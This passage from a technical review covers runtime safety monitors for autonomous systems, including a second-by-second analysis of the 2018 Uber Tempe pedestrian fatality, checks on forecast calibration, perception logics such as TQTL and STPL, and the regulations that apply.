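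Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues also tested a running check for sensors that fail during use. It predicts each reading from earlier readings and doses, subtracts a fixed allowance from the size of the error, and adds the result to a total that cannot fall below zero. With an allowance of 5 mg/dL and an alarm limit of 20, three readings in a row that are 12 mg/dL too high raise the total to 7, 14 and then 21, so the alarm comes ten minutes after the first bad reading. *KnowSafe* then has to reconstruct the patient's state from older, trusted readings. With falsified sensor data and this check, it prevented 88.7% of hazards instead of 92.8%, and the share of runs in which glucose fell below 70 rose from 0.7% to 3.5%.

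## The 2018 Tempe collision: when the predictions are wrong

A monitor that computes a probability relies on a model to predict what will happen next, and that model can be wrong even when every sensor works. The record of a fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona, is detailed enough to trace such an error second by second.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crossing. The car was driving itself at about 44 miles per hour, or 20 metres per second. The operator behind the wheel was supposed to watch the road but was looking at a phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), names the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It lists Uber's inadequate risk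 assessment and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors.

### The last six seconds

The car was in the right-hand lane, and the woman came from the left. The table follows the NTSB's timeline, with distances estimated from the recorded speeds. "Other" means an unknown object.

| Time before impact (s) | Distance to impact (m) | Classified as | Predicted path | In the car's path? |
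|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 110 | vehicle | none | no |
| 5.2 | 100 | other | stationary | no |
| 4.2 | 80 | vehicle | stationary | no |
| 3.9 | 75 | vehicle | along the left lane | no |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 75 to 50 | vehicle and other in turn | left lane and stationary in turn | no |
| 2.6 | 50 | bicycle | stationary | no |
| 2.5 | 48 | bicycle | along the left lane | no |
| 1.5 | 28 | other | stationary | partly |
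| 1.2 | 22 | bicycle | along the car's lane | yes |

The software predicted an object's path from its class and its earlier positions. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along that lane, and it treated an unknown object as stationary. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the earlier positions, so it lost the evidence that the woman was moving across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian. According to the NTSB, the design did not account for people who cross the road outside a crosswalk.

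The NTSB places her about 3 metres from the central kerb when the radar first detected her. Based on the lane widths, the point of impact was about 12 metres from the kerb. She therefore covered roughly 9 metres in 5.6 seconds, or 1.6 metres per second. If her pace was steady, a model that simply extrapolated her movement would have put her in front of the car.

### What the two monitors would have reported

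A distance requirement and a collision-probability requirement for this scene could be

G[0,6] (d ≥ 1)

P≥0.99 [ G[0,6] no_collision ]

where d is the distance in metres between the car and the nearest road user. Both look six seconds ahead, so the collision lies inside the window in every row of the table. The verdicts below are inferences from the timeline, on the assumption that both monitors used the car's own estimates and predictions.

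The predicted path along the left lane would have satisfied the distance requirement. The lanes were 4.1 metres wide, so if the car was 2 metres wide and the bicycle 0.6, a bicycle in the middle of the left lane would have passed 2.8 metres from the car's side, a robustness of 1.8 metres. The verdict at 1.5 seconds is unclear because the software had planned to steer around the object and the timeline does not give the clearance. The requirement failed at 1.2 seconds.

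The probability requirement is harder to assess because the software generated several possible paths for each object, but the timeline gives only one at a time and no probabilities. Suppose the monitor had placed a Gaussian distribution around the published path. With a sideways standard deviation of 1 metre, a clearance of 2.8 metres gives a probability of 0.997, which meets the threshold. The requirement would have failed only if the standard deviation had exceeded 1.2 metres. This monitor, too, would probably have raised its first alarm between 1.5 and 1.2 seconds before impact.

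Sampling more trajectories would not have helped, because they would have come from the same wrong distribution.

A better predictor would have given the probabilistic monitor an advantage. If the predictor had assigned a 6% chance to "crosses the road" and 94% to "stays in the left lane", the collision-free probability would have been about 0.94 and the monitor would have raised an alarm. A distance monitor that used only the most likely path would still have reported no problem.

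An engineer can also build a monitor that doesn't use predictions. One that checked only the current distance would have reported a violation about 0.06 seconds before impact. One that allowed for any sideways movement of up to 2 metres per second would have detected the danger early, but it would also have raised an alarm for every bicycle in the next lane more than 28 metres ahead.

### How much an earlier alarm was worth

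Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and allowed the deceleration to increase by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. Within these limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop, so it had to start braking about 2.2 seconds before impact.

At 1.2 seconds before impact, 22 metres remained. The Tempe police estimated that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which gives a stopping distance of about 21 metres once the brakes are fully on. Even this late alarm could have made the impact much less severe. But the software held back braking for one second in emergencies, because Uber feared that the car would react violently to false alarms. It then sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown, because it was not designed to brake hard when braking could only soften a collision.

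### Comparing each forecast with what followed

A monitor can check the predictor by waiting a second and comparing the forecast position with the measured one, as Tiger and Heintz did with their drone. In Tempe, the software predicted 5.2 seconds before impact that the object would stay where it was. At her average pace, the woman had moved about 1.6 metres by 4.2 seconds. With a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, the 95% range would have extended 0.6 metres either way, so the prediction would have failed the check while the car was still about 80 metres away.

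This works only if the monitor knows that both measurements belong to the same object. Between the two measurements, Uber's software changed the object's class from "other" to "vehicle" and discarded its history. A separate monitor would have had to match the measurements by their positions.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes, and removed the one-second delay. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the company then replayed the sensor data through a version from September 2018. Uber reported that this version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, predicted that she would cross, and began to brake more than 4 seconds before impact. The result shows that the sensor data were good enough for software to predict the crossing and brake. It is weaker evidence of how the new version would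 perform in other accidents, because Uber had changed the software after studying this one.

### Do 6% events happen 6% of the time?

A single forecast can reveal a gross error, but checking a probability such as 6% takes many forecasts. A predictor is calibrated if events that it gives a 6% probability happen about 6% of the time.

Suppose a fleet of cars forecasts a 6% chance that a pedestrian will step into the road in each of 1,000 encounters, with each encounter counted only once. If the forecasts are accurate, about 60 pedestrians should do so, and anything from 45 to 75 would be unremarkable. If 120 do, the forecasts understate the danger. Forecasts that a pedestrian will enter the lane are easier to check than forecasts of a collision, because collisions are rare and a car that predicts one will brake.

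*EGT* (2026), a study of robots that predict whether they can cross a stretch of terrain, does this kind of check. In the group with the lowest forecasts, the average predicted chance of success was 0.066, but the robots succeeded 21% of the time, so those forecasts were too cautious. The method predicted certain success 485 times and was right 481 times, or 99.2%. A monitor with a threshold of 0.99 would have approved all 485 attempts, but the 95% interval for the true success rate runs from 0.979 to 0.997, so the data cannot show whether the requirement was met.

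Calibration can also be lost after deployment. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift*, present a monitor that needs only the forecasts and the outcomes, with no access to the model. They describe errors in calibration with the function

g(x) = δx^γ / (δx^γ + (1 − x)^γ)

where x is the forecast and g(x) the corrected probability. If δ and γ are both 1, the forecasts need no correction. For a neural network that distinguished vehicles from animals in 10,000 test images, the best fit was δ = 0.89 and γ = 0.17. By this formula, a score of 0.99 for "vehicle" corresponded to a real probability of only about 0.66. A PrSTL monitor that took the score at face value would have been badly wrong.

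The monitor keeps a running total, called a CUSUM, similar to the one that *KnowSafe* uses to detect failing glucose sensors. The total measures the evidence for a particular kind of miscalibration, and each outcome raises or lowers it. Suppose the monitor tests whether events have twice the forecast odds, so that an event forecast at 6% actually has an 11.3% chance of happening.

- If the event happens, the total rises by ln(0.113/0.06), or about 0.63.
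- If it does not, the total falls by about 0.06, but never below zero.
- An alarm follows when the total exceeds a limit chosen to keep false alarms rare.

If the real probability is 11.3%, the total grows by about 0.02 per forecast on average, so it reaches a limit of 3 after roughly 150 forecasts. That is quick for a fleet but useless within a single encounter like the one in Tempe, which involved one pedestrian and lasted less than six seconds.

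Comparing two predictors can be more informative than scoring one. Henzinger and colleagues' alignment monitor scores a model's prediction of each next state, and one version computes the difference between the model's score and a reference model's. For a car, the reference could be a program that predicts every object will continue its recent movement in a straight line. If it predicts pedestrians better than the car's main predictor, something is wrong with the main predictor. Another version gives more weight to important predictions, so that thousands of parked cars do not hide errors about a few pedestrians. Both versions assume that the monitor can observe the true state, an assumption that failed in Tempe.

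### Logics for what a car perceives

The changing classes were themselves a warning, and a monitor can detect such changes without knowing what the object really is. STL is awkward for this because its formulas refer to a fixed set of signals, while the number of objects in a camera image changes constantly. Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL) adds expressions for "every object" and "some object", and its formulas can compare an object's class or confidence score at different times. *Specifying and Evaluating Quality Metrics for Vision-based Perception Systems* (Balakrishnan, Puranic and colleagues, 2019) applied TQTL to two image-recognition networks, YOLO and SqueezeDet, and showed that it can give useful information even without correct labels for comparison.

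Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL) adds positions, areas and overlaps. In *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022), Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues cite the Tempe accident as a reason for developing STPL. One of their requirements is that a new object must receive a class within one second and keep that class until the object disappears. They tested this requirement on six consecutive images from KITTI, a public collection of driving data. The SqueezeDet detector violated it by classifying the same object as a cyclist in the second image, a pedestrian in the third and a cyclist again in the fourth.

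If "other" counts as no class, the Tempe timeline would have violated this rule once the classification switched from "vehicle" back to "other", between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before impact. At 3.8 seconds the car was still 75 metres away. This is again an inference, and it depends on how the software numbered its objects. If every reclassified object received a new number, the monitor would have received a series of short-lived objects, none of which changed class. Hekmatnejad and colleagues offer a more complicated formula that matches objects by overlapping positions. Their own example needs it, because number 3 refers to one pedestrian in the first image and apparently to another in the second.

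An alarm from this rule means that the classification is unstable, not that a collision is likely, and a car cannot brake hard every time a distant cyclist is briefly classified as a pedestrian. Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest a more lenient rule that requires the class to be right in, for example, four of five images. A monitor could also widen the predictive distribution after every change of class. In Tempe, a sideways standard deviation above 1.2 metres would have made the probability requirement fail while the car could still stop.

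The same logic can find errors in training data. Hekmatnejad and colleagues used a rule about hidden objects to check the human-made labels in 21 KITTI recordings and found inconsistent "largely occluded" labels in 17 of them. Their program works on recordings. Depending on the formula, it took between 0.008 and 64 seconds to process 200 images with up to 24 objects each. With a formula that compares three objects at a time, increasing the number of objects from 20 to 40 made the program take about eight times as long.

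Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021), in *PerceMon*, had already presented a monitor that runs during the drive, for a closely related logic. One rule requires that an object detected with high confidence, away from the edge of the image, was also in the previous image. Another requires an object's outlines in consecutive images to overlap by at least 30%. With ten objects, checking each rule took about 0.6 milliseconds or less per image. One simulated scene, in which a cyclist crossed a poorly lit road after sunset, resembled the accident. But the paper reports only computing times, so it does not show whether the monitor detected the perception failures.

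### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent monitors check other parts of the system for warning signs. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) presents a method that learns human-readable rules describing when perception is unreliable. A monitor then checks for these conditions during the drive.

In *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) write formulas that refer to embeddings instead of object classes. Embeddings are the lists of numbers a neural network uses to represent sensor data. In tests with robots that handle objects, the monitor's verdicts closely matched what actually happened. Such a monitor does not need to classify an object as a "vehicle" or a "bicycle", but it still relies on the network to represent the relevant differences.

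Some newer driving models write out their reasoning before they produce a path. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) checks whether the two agree, for example whether the path stays in the lane when the reasoning calls for it. Because the model can replan every 0.1 seconds, an inconsistent plan may be replaced before the car has followed much of it. The study therefore also combines the verdicts from five consecutive plans, which could also help with unstable object classifications. It tested this on 92 cases, 25 of them inconsistent, and measured only agreement with human judgements, so whether such alarms make driving safer remains untested.

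### What rules and standards require

In 2019, the NTSB criticised US federal guidance for providing no means of evaluating an automated driving system. Rules and standards elsewhere now require monitoring in service, but they mostly require manufacturers to collect data from their vehicles and look for problems over months, rather than use monitors like those above.

UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that keep their lane automatically. Manufacturers must monitor safety-relevant incidents and report critical ones to the approval authorities. The regulation's driving requirements are deterministic. At 60 kilometres per hour, for example, the car must normally stay at least 1.6 seconds, or about 27 metres, behind the vehicle ahead. An STL monitor can check this rule directly. The UN has also drawn up a broader regulation for automated driving systems. It combines a safety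 case (a documented argument that the system is safe enough) with monitoring and reporting in service.

ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken. The Tempe accident is an example, since the car reported no sensor or system failure. The standard requires manufacturers to keep looking for unknown hazards after vehicles go on sale. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case and indicators that show when one of the safety case's assumptions no longer holds. The calibration of pedestrian forecasts could be such an indicator.

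None of these documents requires a car to compute a probability while driving and compare it with a limit. A manufacturer that adopts P≥0.99 for the next ten seconds has to choose that threshold on its own, and the safety case has to justify both the threshold and the predictor.
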